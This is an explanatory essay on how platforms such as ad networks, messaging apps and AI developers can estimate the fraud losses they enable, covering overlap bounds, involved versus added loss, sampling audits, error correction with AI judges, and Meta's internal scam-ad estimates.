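# Estimating the fraud a platform enables when it sees only its own side of the transaction

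## What a platform sees, and which loss is being estimated

Online fraud usually passes through several companies' services before any money moves. A fraudster may place an advertisement on a social network, draw the people who respond into a messaging app, write to them with the help of an AI model, and collect the money through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. The first three are *upstream platforms*, meaning services that fraudsters use early in this sequence and that do not see the payment. The *downstream loss* is the money the victim loses. The victim knows the amount, and the bank or the police may know it too, but the upstream platform normally does not.

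Regulators, legislators and the companies that run platforms want to know how much is lost to fraud that involves a given platform. The figure matters for deciding how much a company should spend on preventing abuse, who should compensate victims, and whether a new safeguard has worked. No single set of records contains it, so an analyst has to estimate it from counts of abuse on the platform, victims' reports to surveys and authorities, and some link between the two. Much of the method comes from statisticians and epidemiologists, who have worked on problems of the same form for decades.

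### One investment scam from first contact to payment

In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four "investment clubs". According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), they took at least $14 million from US retail investors between January 2024 and January 2025. The agency alleges the following sequence.

It began with advertisements on social media, some of which included deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. The ad network has a record of the advertiser's account and payment details, the content of the ad, and how many people saw it or clicked on it, but not of what happened after the click.

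People who responded joined WhatsApp groups. In each group a "professor" commented on the markets and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both sent trading tips that they falsely said came from AI-generated "signals". Some of the members who posted screenshots of winning trades appear to have been part of the scheme. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, holds records of the accounts, the groups and any complaints from users. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, Meta cannot read them unless a member reports them.

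An AI developer may hold a record of the same stage. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned networks, probably in Cambodia and Nigeria, that ran much the same scheme, with fake investment firms, online ads, private messaging groups and fictitious trading platforms. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write and translate correspondence and to fill their websites and social media accounts. One operation had the model write biographies for invented investment experts, then pasted in what appear to be messages from its targets and asked for replies in the expert's voice. A developer can therefore read part of the conversation, including the target's messages, without learning whether the target paid.

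The professors and assistants next sent members to open accounts at Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor. These websites showed live prices and account balances like a real exchange, but no trading took place on them. Investors funded their accounts by bank wire, by handing cash to a courier, or by sending crypto assets to an "unhosted" wallet, meaning one that no exchange manages. The victim's bank has the date, amount and receiving account for a wire, but at most a record of a withdrawal for cash. If the victim bought the crypto assets on a legitimate exchange, that exchange has a record of the purchase and the transfer out. The record shows the receiving wallet's address but not its owner's name, because an unhosted wallet requires no identity check.

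Most of the losses came later still. Investors paid in more money to buy newly issued tokens of companies that did not exist, and when they tried to withdraw their balance, the platforms demanded fees first. One victim could therefore make several payments by different routes over several months, and these could appear as unrelated events in the records of two or three institutions.

Only the victim sees the whole path from the ad to the last payment. Police and regulators learn of it if the victim reports the fraud and someone asks where the contact began. Even the victim cannot tell which AI model, if any, wrote the messages. Hoffmann (2025) met the same obstacle when classifying more than 200 incidents of harm from AI in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, because outsiders generally cannot tell which model a system uses. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace*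 (2026) describes a similar problem with computer intrusions. Model developers see what attackers attempt but little of what results, while the security firms closest to the damage usually cannot establish that the attacker used AI at all.

### Loss as a product of three factors

Whatever the platform, the loss that runs through it obeys a simple identity:

loss = abusive uses × conversion rate × average loss per success

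The *conversion rate* is the share of fraud attempts that end in a payment. Suppose fraudsters on an AI service hold 20,000 abusive conversations in a year, each with a different target. If 0.5% of them end in a payment, 100 people pay. If they lose an average of $8,000, the total loss is $800,000.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the three numbers sit in different places.

| Party | Abusive uses | Conversion rate | Average loss per success |
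|---|---|---|---|
| Ad network | Ads, views and clicks | No | No |
| Messaging app | Accounts, groups and user reports | No | No |
| AI developer | Accounts and conversations | Rarely, if a pasted message mentions a payment | Rarely |
| Bank or crypto exchange | No | No: it has successes without the attempts | Yes, for payments it recognises as fraud |
| Victim | Only the contacts he or she noticed | No | Own loss only |
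| Police or regulator | No | No | Yes, for cases that victims report |

No single party can compute the conversion rate from its own files, because the numerator (people who paid) lies downstream and the denominator (attempts) lies upstream.

The identity also holds only if all three factors refer to the same unit. An ad network may count ads, and thousands of people may see one ad, so the matching "conversion rate" is the number of paying victims per ad, which can exceed one. An AI developer may count accounts, conversations or messages. Multiplying a count of messages by a conversion rate per target gives a meaningless figure, and the error is easy to make because each number may be correct on its own. The "average" loss must also be the arithmetic mean, because multiplying the median loss by the number of victims understates the total when a few victims lose very large sums.

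Averages also mislead when the abuse includes different types of fraud. Suppose a platform finds 100,000 abusive conversations. In 90,000 of them, fraudsters draft bulk text messages, which convert once in 10,000 and bring in $1,000 each time. In the other 10,000, they run long investment scams, which convert once in 100 and bring in $50,000 each time. The bulk texts cost victims $9,000 and the investment scams cost them $5 million. An analyst who knows only the two conversion rates and the two loss figures, and takes the simple average of each, will multiply 100,000 by 0.505% by $25,500 and get almost $12.9 million, more than two and a half times the true loss. Applying the identity to each type of fraud separately and adding the results avoids this error, but it requires the platform to sort its abusive uses by type and someone downstream to sort the losses the same way.

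### Why two good datasets do not make an estimate

Putting good upstream data beside good downstream data does not supply the missing link between them. Suppose two good surveys find that 60% of adults saw a scam ad on a certain network last year and that 5% of adults lost money to fraud. We still can't work out from these figures what share of adults both saw a scam ad there and lost money.

The share of adults who both saw the ad and lost money could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It is 5% if everyone who lost money had seen the ad, and zero if every victim was among the 40% who never saw it. In a country of 50 million adults, that range runs from nobody to 2.5 million people, and the results of both surveys would be the same in either case.

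The general rule needs only the two shares. If a share *p* of a population has one characteristic and a share *q* has another, the share with both lies between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

The upper limit is the smaller of the two shares, since the people with both characteristics cannot outnumber the people with either one. The share with at least one characteristic equals *p* + *q* minus the overlap, and it cannot exceed 1, so the overlap must be at least *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that number is negative. The lower limit is therefore above zero only when the two shares add up to more than the whole population. If 97% of adults had seen the ad, at least 2% would have both seen it and lost money. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, though the idea goes back to George Boole in 1854.

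They are a standard tool in data combination, which economists use when no single sample contains all the variables they need. *The Econometrics of Data Combination* (Ridder and Moffitt, 2007) surveys the field. *On Proxy Variables and Categorical Data Fusion* (Zhang, 2015) separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Sampling uncertainty* comes from asking too few people and shrinks as the survey grows. *Identification uncertainty* comes from never observing the two characteristics in the same person, and it would remain even with an infinite number of respondents. Doubling the size of a platform's abuse audit would therefore make its estimate of *p* more precise without telling it more about the overlap.

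Analysts commonly multiply the two figures. Sixty per cent of 5% is 3%, which is correct if seeing the ad and losing money are unrelated, but they may well be related. Fraudsters aim their ads at people they expect to pay, which would push the true figure above 3%, while heavy users of a network may be better at spotting scams, which would push it below. D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu (2018), in *Statistical Matching and the Likelihood Principle*, point out that such an assumption cannot be tested with the available data. Many different "worlds" could have produced the same two datasets, and an analyst who assumes independence has picked one. They recommend describing all the possible worlds, then looking for information that rules some out.

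A variable that appears in both datasets can do this. Suppose both surveys also record age, and that half the adults are over 50.

| Age group | Saw the ad | Lost money | Possible share who did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 98% | 8% | 6% to 8% |
| 50 and under | 22% | 2% | 0% to 2% |
| All adults | 60% | 5% | 3% to 5% |

The totals are unchanged, but the range has shrunk from 0–5% to 3–5% because almost everyone over 50 saw the ad. The numbers in this example favor the argument. Real shared variables often narrow the range much less, though they never widen it. Zhang found that the most useful shared variables are *proxies*, which measure nearly the same thing as the missing variable, as registration as a job-seeker does for unemployment.

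Logic can also rule out some combinations of facts. D'Orazio and colleagues give the example that nobody can be both ten years old and married. In fraud, a person who has never opened an app cannot have met a scammer in it, so asking victims which apps they use already narrows the range. The most direct remedy is to observe both facts about the same person, either by asking victims how the contact began or by *record linkage*, which matches entries in two organisations' files that concern the same person, account or case.

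Even a perfectly measured overlap would not quite answer the question, because a person can see a scam ad, ignore it, and later lose money to a phone scammer. That person belongs to both the 5% and the 60%, but the ad network had nothing to do with the loss.

### Involved loss and added loss

The quantity to estimate therefore has to refer to the fraud itself, and there are two reasonable candidates. *Involved loss* is the total loss from frauds in which the fraudster used the platform at any point. *Added loss* is the part of that loss that would not have happened if the fraudster had been unable to use the platform. If a gang would otherwise have bought the same ads from a competitor and taken the same money, the involved loss is the whole sum and the added loss is zero.

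Involved loss is easier to establish than added loss because it depends only on what happened. Estimating added loss also requires a measure of how much less the fraudster would have earned without the platform. For an AI model, the gap between the two may be wide. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025) summarises a talk in which OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs described most of the scam activity his team sees as fitting AI into existing scam playbooks. Interpol, in its contribution to the Paris Peace Forum paper, likewise observes that the criminal capability AI adds is hard to assess because AI may be one enabling factor within a broader criminal scheme.

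Epidemiologists met the same distinction earlier in the *population attributable fraction*, the share of a disease that they assign to a risk factor such as obesity. They compute it by comparing the risk in the whole population with the risk among people without the factor. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) notes that people read the number both as the share of disease that the factor explains and as the share that would disappear if the factor did. Levine argues that the second reading makes sense only if one can name an intervention that would remove the factor and change nothing else. Ending obesity through diet would affect mortality differently from ending it through liposuction. The word "unavailable" in the definition of added loss also has to refer to a specific intervention. Banning one gang's accounts, refusing all financial advertisements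 from unverified buyers, and closing the service altogether are different interventions, and each has its own added loss.

Levine also warns that exposure, if defined broadly enough, will account for every case. If being older than 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction can reach 100%, even though this reveals nothing about the cause. Involved loss has the same weakness, since mobile networks and electricity suppliers are both involved in a great many scams.

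When more than one platform publishes a figure, adding the figures together can count the same loss more than once. The British newspaper The Independent reported on a scam in which ChatGPT wrote the first text message and a link led to a WhatsApp chat. The fraudsters then moved the victim to Telegram, set a task of liking videos on TikTok, and asked for a deposit into a crypto account. Any money lost counts towards the involved loss of every one of those services. Meta has said, in a statement covered by SecurityWeek, that scam centres often target people on many platforms at once to evade detection, so such cases are not unusual.

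An invented example with four scams and a total loss of $1 million shows what this does to the sums.

| Scam | Loss | Ad network | Messaging app | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | Used | Used | Used |
| B | $300,000 | Used | Used | – |
| C | $200,000 | – | Used | Used |
| D | $100,000 | Used | – | Used |
| Involved loss | | $800,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 |

Each platform's figure is correct, but their shares of the total are 80%, 90% and 70%, which add up to 240%. Anyone who sums the dollar amounts will report $2.4 million of fraud when victims lost $1 million, so involved losses of different platforms should never be added together. An analyst who wants shares that add up to 100% can count by combination of platforms instead: all three together account for 40% of the money, the ad network with the messaging app for 30%, the messaging app with the AI model for 20%, and the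 ad network with the AI model for 10%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes a related approach in epidemiology, assigning weights to sets of causes that act together so that the weights sum to exactly 100%.

Now suppose that without the ad network, the gang behind B would have reached nobody, while those behind A and D would have advertised elsewhere and earned the same. The ad network's added loss is then $300,000. Suppose that without the messaging app, all the gangs would have switched to another, and only the gang behind B would have lost takings in the move, by a third. The app's added loss is then $100,000. Suppose that without the AI model, the gang behind C could not have written in its victims' language, while the others would have hired translators. The model's added loss is then $200,000. The added shares are 30% for the ad network, 10% for the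 messaging app and 20% for the AI model.

These added shares happen to sum to less than 100%, but they don't have to. If a scam needs an ad, a chat and a translation, and the fraudster has no substitute for any of them, removing any one prevents the whole loss, so each of the three platforms has an added share of 100%. Levine notes that, for this reason, attributable fractions calculated one cause at a time usually sum to more than 100%. The sum can also be too low. Two interchangeable ad networks may each have an added loss of zero, because the fraudster can always switch to the other, even though closing both would have stopped the fraud. Added loss measures the effect of removing one service while the rest stay in place, so a regulator considering a rule for all of them needs a separate estimate.

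### What else to fix before counting

"Loss" needs a definition. One Morocoin investor in the SEC case deposited $50,000 in cash and later believed he had made about $300,000 on a token offering. His loss is the $50,000, plus any fees he paid trying to get money out. The $300,000 was only a number on a website, but a victim who had watched it grow might well report it as his loss in a survey.

A platform's share of fraud depends on whether it is measured by cases or by money. In the four-scam example, every platform appears in three of the four cases, but their shares of the money range from 70% to 90%. The gap can be much larger in practice. In UK banks' figures, frauds that start online make up a far greater share of cases than of money. A platform will prefer the measure that makes its share look smaller, which is money if its frauds are many and small, and cases if they are few and large.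 The measure should therefore be chosen before anyone has seen the results.

The estimate also depends on whether losses are counted before reimbursement (gross) or after it (net). If a bank refunds a victim in full, the victim's net loss is zero, but the bank bears the cost and the fraudster keeps the money. Gross loss is usually better for estimating what a platform enabled, because refunds depend on the bank and on national law and have little to do with the platform's conduct. Net loss suits a study of hardship among victims. In either case, attempted fraud should be counted separately, because a $20,000 transfer that the bank blocks shows that the scam reached its last step, but the $20,000 was not lost.

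Differences in country and year cause some of the worst mismatches. The SEC's $14 million covers only investors in the United States, although the holders of the internet accounts behind the trading sites were in China and Malaysia. An ad network or an AI developer may count abuse worldwide, and multiplying that count by an average American loss gives a figure that doesn't measure any country's losses. The scheme also ran from one January to the next, and a person who clicked on an ad in November may have made the largest payment in February, so the estimate has to date each loss by either first contact or payment.

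A complete specification might be "all money that residents of the United States paid in 2024, before refunds, in completed investment frauds in which the fraudster used a given messaging app at any point." If the last clause is changed to count only money that they would not have paid without the app, the answer may change even though the records are the same. In the four-scam example, this change reduces the messaging app's figure from $900,000 to $100,000.

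## Counting abuse on the platform by random sampling

Of the three factors that make up the loss, an upstream platform can best measure the number of abusive uses. Most large platforms publish a figure that resembles this number. Google's *Transparency Center* lists 8.3 billion "bad ads" blocked in 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists 159 million scam ads removed in the same year, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. Both figures cover only what the company caught, so neither is a count of the scam ads that users saw.

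### Why removals, bans and user reports fall short

A removal count equals the amount of abuse multiplied by the share that the platform catches. Suppose a network removes 1 million scam ads one year and 2 million the next. The number of scam ads may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while the share caught rose from 30% to 60%. The 92% doesn't measure the share caught either, because its denominator is only the ads that Meta removed, so it would be the same if another 500 million scam ads had run without being removed.

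The number of bans depends on how sure a company wants to be before it acts. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in late 2025, Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. A lower threshold would produce more bans from the same amount of fraud.

User reports depend on whether people recognise a scam, can find the reporting form, and expect anything to happen. People who believe a scam have no reason to report it at the time. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Users who get no response may stop reporting, which lowers the count even though the fraud continues. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling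 and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports on Pinterest, an image-sharing service, and the amount of violating content that users saw.

### How a sampling audit works

*Prevalence* is the share of all items on a platform that are abusive, including those nobody caught. A *sampling audit* estimates it by drawing items at random and having someone judge each one. A large platform takes in millions of items every day, too many for people to judge them all, but *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that human judgments of a random sample give an unbiased estimate of prevalence.

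The auditor starts by choosing a unit, such as an ad or a conversation, and a list of units to sample from. The estimate leaves out anything missing from the list. For its Violative View Rate, YouTube samples videos that people have viewed but leaves out livestreams, unless they have since become ordinary videos. An ad network that samples only ads still running will miss those it removed an hour earlier, after thousands of people had seen them. An app with end-to-end encryption can't list the contents of its messages. It could sample accounts instead and judge them by their activity, though with more mistakes.

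The auditor has to draw units at random, with a known chance of selection for each one. If the auditor picks units that users reported or a classifier flagged, the result reflects what gets reported or flagged rather than how much abuse is on the platform.

Judges then compare each item with a written definition, and the choice of definition can matter more than anything else in the audit. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at users there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules, while the rest, in the words of an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The rest included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as major tech companies. An audit that used Meta's policy as its definition would have counted most of the police's examples as harmless.

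Measured prevalence can also change when users' experience hasn't. In 2025 YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling, which slightly raised its Violative View Rate. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and workflows for its reviewers. An auditor comparing two years needs the same definition and equally good reviewers for both samples.

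Finally, the auditor scales the result up. Suppose judges find 20 scams in a random sample of 10,000 ads from a network that ran 50 million. The estimated prevalence *p* is 0.2%, which corresponds to 100,000 scam ads. For a simple random sample of *n* items, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11% to 0.29%, or from 56,000 to 144,000 ads. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so a sample of 10,000 would estimate the share just as precisely on a network with 50 billion ads. The relative precision depends on how many abusive items the sample contains. An auditor needs about 96 of them to get within 20% of the true figure, which means judging 480,000 items if the prevalence is 0.02%.

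### Items, views or revenue

The same abuse can look large or small depending on the unit counted. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that reports illegal content to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, had 26,255 Facebook pages taken down in 2025 for fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), the group estimated that these pages accounted for about 5.9 million ads with a combined reach of about 2.34 billion. That is roughly 225 ads per page and a reach of about 400 per ad.

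Shares differ between units too, as in this invented ad network:

| Unit | Whole network | Scam ads | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 1 million | 20,000 | 2% |
| Views | 10 billion | 50 million | 0.5% |
| Revenue | $50 million | $500,000 | 1% |

The scam ads get fewer views than the average ad because the network removes many of them early, and they bring in more money per view because the fraudsters bid high. On another network, a few scam ads might reach millions of people each, so scams would make up a larger share of views than of ads.

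To sample by views, the auditor draws individual views at random, so that an ad with a million views is a thousand times as likely to come up as an ad with a thousand. Dobi and colleagues write the resulting prevalence as

Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ,

where *C*ⱼ is the number of views of item *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing views with dollars gives the share of revenue.

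Views are usually the best choice for estimating losses, because people have to see an ad before it can deceive them. The conversion rate must then be payments per view. Revenue measures how much a platform earns from fraud, which matters for setting fines, but it doesn't reliably indicate the number of victims. Meta, for instance, began charging suspected fraudsters more to win its ad auctions. Such a policy could reduce the number of people who see scam ads while raising the revenue from each view.

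### When abuse is rare

A random sample may contain no abuse even when the platform has some. If the prevalence is 0.02%, a sample of 10,000 items has about a 13.5% chance of containing no abusive ones. An auditor who finds none should therefore also report an upper limit on the prevalence. By the *rule of three*, if none of *n* randomly drawn items is abusive, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

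The rule follows from the probability of drawing *n* harmless items in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 10,000 items the limit is 0.03%, so on a service with a billion conversations a year, up to 300,000 could still be abusive. The rule also assumes that judges recognise all the abuse they see, and if they recognise only half of it, the limit doubles.

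*Stratified sampling* makes better use of the judges' time. The auditor divides the items into groups, samples a larger share of the suspicious group, and scales up each group's results separately. For example, if a classifier gives 100,000 of a network's 10 million ads a high risk score, the auditor might draw 5,000 ads from that group and 5,000 from the rest.

| Group | Ads | Sampled | Scams found | Estimated scams |
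|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100,000 | 5,000 | 750 | 15,000 |
| Low score | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 1,980 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 751 | 16,980 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.17%, with a margin of roughly 4,000 ads either way. A simple random sample of 10,000 ads would have contained about 17 scams and given a margin of roughly 8,000 ads. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single scam found in the low-score group, which counts as 1,980 ads in the estimate. Reviewing that group is tedious and turns up almost nothing, but without it the audit would measure only the scams the classifier already detects.

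Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no item has a zero chance. The estimate weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the oversampling of risky content. The score affects only which items get judged, not the verdict. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violating items this way as in a sample of the same size drawn by views alone.

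Sampling can also favor high-score items too strongly. In the team's simulation, using the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score. This happens because the few low-score items that are sampled then carry very large weights.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the judges have made no mistakes. Two numbers describe how often real ones do. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly abusive items that a reviewer or classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves unflagged. If π is the true prevalence, then

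flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

The first term covers abusive items that the judge flags, and the second covers harmless items flagged by mistake. Solving for π gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When abuse is rare, the correction can be very large. For example, a platform might have 10 million conversations with a true abuse prevalence of 0.02%, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

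| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,998 | 11,798 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,988,002 | 9,988,202 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 |

About 85% of the flags are false, and the flagged share of 0.118% is almost six times the true prevalence. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are 4,999 harmless conversations for every abusive one. A specificity of 99.9% isn't unrealistically low. Meta says it removed less than 0.1% of all Facebook and Instagram content by mistake in one quarter, which implies only that its specificity was above 99.9%.

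With the exact error rates, the formula gives the true prevalence, (0.00118 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0002, or 0.02%. But a small error in the specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. An auditor who believes the specificity is 99.95% will get a prevalence of 0.076%, nearly four times the truth, and one who believes it is 99.88% will get a negative number. Even if the auditor measures specificity on 100,000 harmless conversations, which would produce about 100 false flags, the corrected prevalence has a margin of error of about 0.022 percentage points, so the interval would include zero. Published intervals don't always include this uncertainty. YouTube states that the interval around its Violative View Rate doesn't account for the quality of its raters.

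A second review of the flagged items works much better. There are only 11,798, and if careful reviewers discard the false flags, 1,800 confirmed cases remain. Dividing by the classifier's 90% sensitivity gives the true number, 2,000. The second reviewers don't need to be nearly as accurate as the classifier, because about 15% of the items they see are abusive. With a specificity of 99%, they would wrongly confirm about 100 of the harmless items.

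The sensitivity is hard to measure because reviewers seldom look at items that nobody flagged. If they see only flagged items, the 200 missed conversations never enter the records, and the classifier appears to miss nothing. The auditor also has to draw a random sample from the unflagged items. A sample of 50,000 would contain one missed case on average. If it contained none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 600 missed cases, so the sensitivity would be at least 1,800 out of 2,400, or 75%. Sampling more heavily among items that scored just below the classifier's threshold narrows the range further.

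Some companies may prefer to test a classifier on scams they already know about, which is cheaper. If those scams come from past removals, the test will overstate the classifier's sensitivity, because it includes only the kinds of scam the company was able to catch. Lists from the police or from victims avoid this bias, but they aren't random samples of fraud either.

### AI models as judges

Language models have made frequent audits affordable. Pinterest uses one to check each sampled item against a written policy, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and now measures prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. People still review a random part of the sample to check the model.

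One of the two main ways to use such a human-judged subsample is to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. The other is *prediction-powered inference*, which measures the model's average error directly and subtracts it. Suppose a model flags 3.0% of 100,000 conversations. In a random subsample of 2,000, the model flags 3.2% and human judges flag 2.4%. The model's rate is 0.8 points too high in the subsample, so the corrected estimate is 3.0% − 0.8% = 2.2%.

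A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the model's labels count:

estimate = human share in subsample + λ × (model's share in full sample − model's share in subsample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human judgments. The auditor chooses the value that gives the smallest variance, so a poor model gets little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods across a wide range of simulated settings and found that prediction-powered inference gave less bias and tighter intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The paper also proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

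Neither method gets around the rarity of fraud. At a prevalence of 0.02%, a random subsample of 2,000 conversations will contain no abusive ones about two times in three, so the subsample that humans judge must also overrepresent suspicious conversations, with weights to correct for this. An ordinary validation set falls far short, as a worked correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which concerns reviews of scientific papers, illustrates. Human labels on 164 pairs of review comments gave the model a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 96.8%. That may be adequate for something common, but in a fraud audit the same correction would give a negative prevalence whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of conversations.

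Reusing old error rates is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of measuring a model's accuracy as a judge in one setting and applying the result in another. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and the variance of the corrected estimate is inversely proportional to the square of this number. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 therefore makes the variance nine times as large. A smaller number also magnifies the error caused by any mismatch in error rates between the two settings.

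Fiedler had AI judges grade two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the quantity was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. In one comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models, the correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. A fraud audit could go wrong in the same way if it compared two languages, or two years, using error rates from only one of them. Pinterest reduces this risk by drawing its human-judged items from the same weighted sample as the rest.

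### Published prevalence figures and scams

Several platforms regularly publish prevalence figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. YouTube (2021) reported a Violative View Rate of 0.16–0.18% when it first published the metric. Snap reports a rate of about 0.01% for the second half of 2025.

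Scams are largely absent from these figures. YouTube leaves spam out of its rate and groups scams with spam in its enforcement reports. Snap publishes separate rates for spam (0.00058%) and impersonation (0.00003%), either of which may include some fraud. Meta has begun to publish data on scams and promises more, but the data it released in March 2026 were a count of removals. Pinterest keeps its absolute levels confidential. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* noted in November 2025 that no platform publicly reported the prevalence of scams.

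Regulators haven't filled the gap. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) puts the number of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram in the millions and their views in the EU in the billions. Those figures don't give a rate without the total number of ad views. The Commission also provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the probability and severity of the risk, and Meta can still reply.

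### Meta's internal estimates

The most detailed public figures on scam ads come from the internal documents that Reuters obtained.

| Quantity | Meta's internal estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads shown to users | 15 billion a day | "Higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
| Yearly revenue from those ads | About $7 billion | The same category |
| Share of 2024 revenue | 10.1%, or about $16 billion | Scams, illegal gambling and banned goods |
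| Share of revenue from China | 19%, then 9%, then 16% | Scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content |

The 15 billion is a count of views, so it can include the same ad many times. Together with the $7 billion, it implies that Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand views of these ads, a rate the company could check against its billing records. The 10.1% was a projection from late 2024 and covers more than scams.

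Meta disputes the 10.1%. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and told Reuters that the true number was lower because "many" of the ads were legitimate, but he declined to give an updated figure. In February 2026 Rima Amin, a Meta policy manager, told an advertising conference that the company had deliberately "cast a wide net", including ads that were merely suspicious and ads from legitimate businesses that scammers appeared to have copied (The Media Leader, *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads*, 2026). At a briefing in March, which The Record covered, a Meta official called the 10% "misleading" and again gave no revenue figure.

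Amin describes a method with high sensitivity and low specificity. If scams brought in 3.5% of revenue and the method caught all of them, the correction formula implies that it must also have flagged about 7% of all other revenue for the flagged share to reach 10.1%. Roughly two-thirds of the flagged money would then not have come from scams. That is plausible for a deliberately broad method, especially one that included gambling and banned goods. But the $7 billion is hard to reconcile with her range of 3–4%, because it is about 4.4% of Meta's revenue and covers only the higher-risk scam ads. Either some of those ads weren't scams, the 3–4% is too low, or the two calculations used different definitions.

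Stone also pointed to a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) gives a fall of more than 50% over 15 months. Either figure could reflect a real decline in scam ads, but neither measures how much of the 2024 revenue came from them. Reports could also have fallen because people gave up on reporting or found it difficult, and the European Commission has preliminarily found the tools for reporting scam ads inadequate.

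The figures for China are better evidence of how the prohibited share of revenue changed than of how large it was. In the second half of 2024, a specialised team cut that share of Meta's China revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, whose work Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. If a method's error rates stay constant, the change in the flagged share equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which cannot exceed 1. The measured fall of 10 points would then mean a true fall of at least 10 points, even if the method flagged too much.

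However, the error rates may have changed. A crackdown removes the ads a company can recognise and leaves the others, so sensitivity falls and the measured improvement is too large. The rebound is evidence that this doesn't explain the whole improvement, because advertisers who had learned to avoid detection would have had little reason to become visible again. But Reuters reported that new agencies were bringing in prohibited ads by then, and these ads may have been easier to spot.

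A small sampling audit could settle the dispute over the 10.1% figure. An auditor would draw dollars of Meta's 2024 ad revenue at random, trace each one to the ad it paid for, and have judges examine the ad. With 1,000 draws, a true share of 10% would give an interval of about 8% to 12%, and a true share of 3.5% would give about 2.4% to 4.6%. These intervals don't overlap, so 1,000 draws would be enough to tell the two shares apart.

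Judging the ads would take more care. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese ad business found that advertisers there could buy tools that make fraudulent ads look innocuous, so judges would need to see the web page behind each ad as users saw it in 2024. They would have to count scams separately from gambling and other banned goods. They should also apply two definitions of a scam, Meta's own policy and a broader one that would cover the Singapore police's examples. With a second sample, drawn by views and published with the total number of ad views, an analyst could convert the 15 billion into a prevalence and use it to estimate losses. All of this would work only if Meta has kept the ads and their landing pages and someone outside the company can check how the samples were drawn.

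## Asking victims: what fraud surveys can measure

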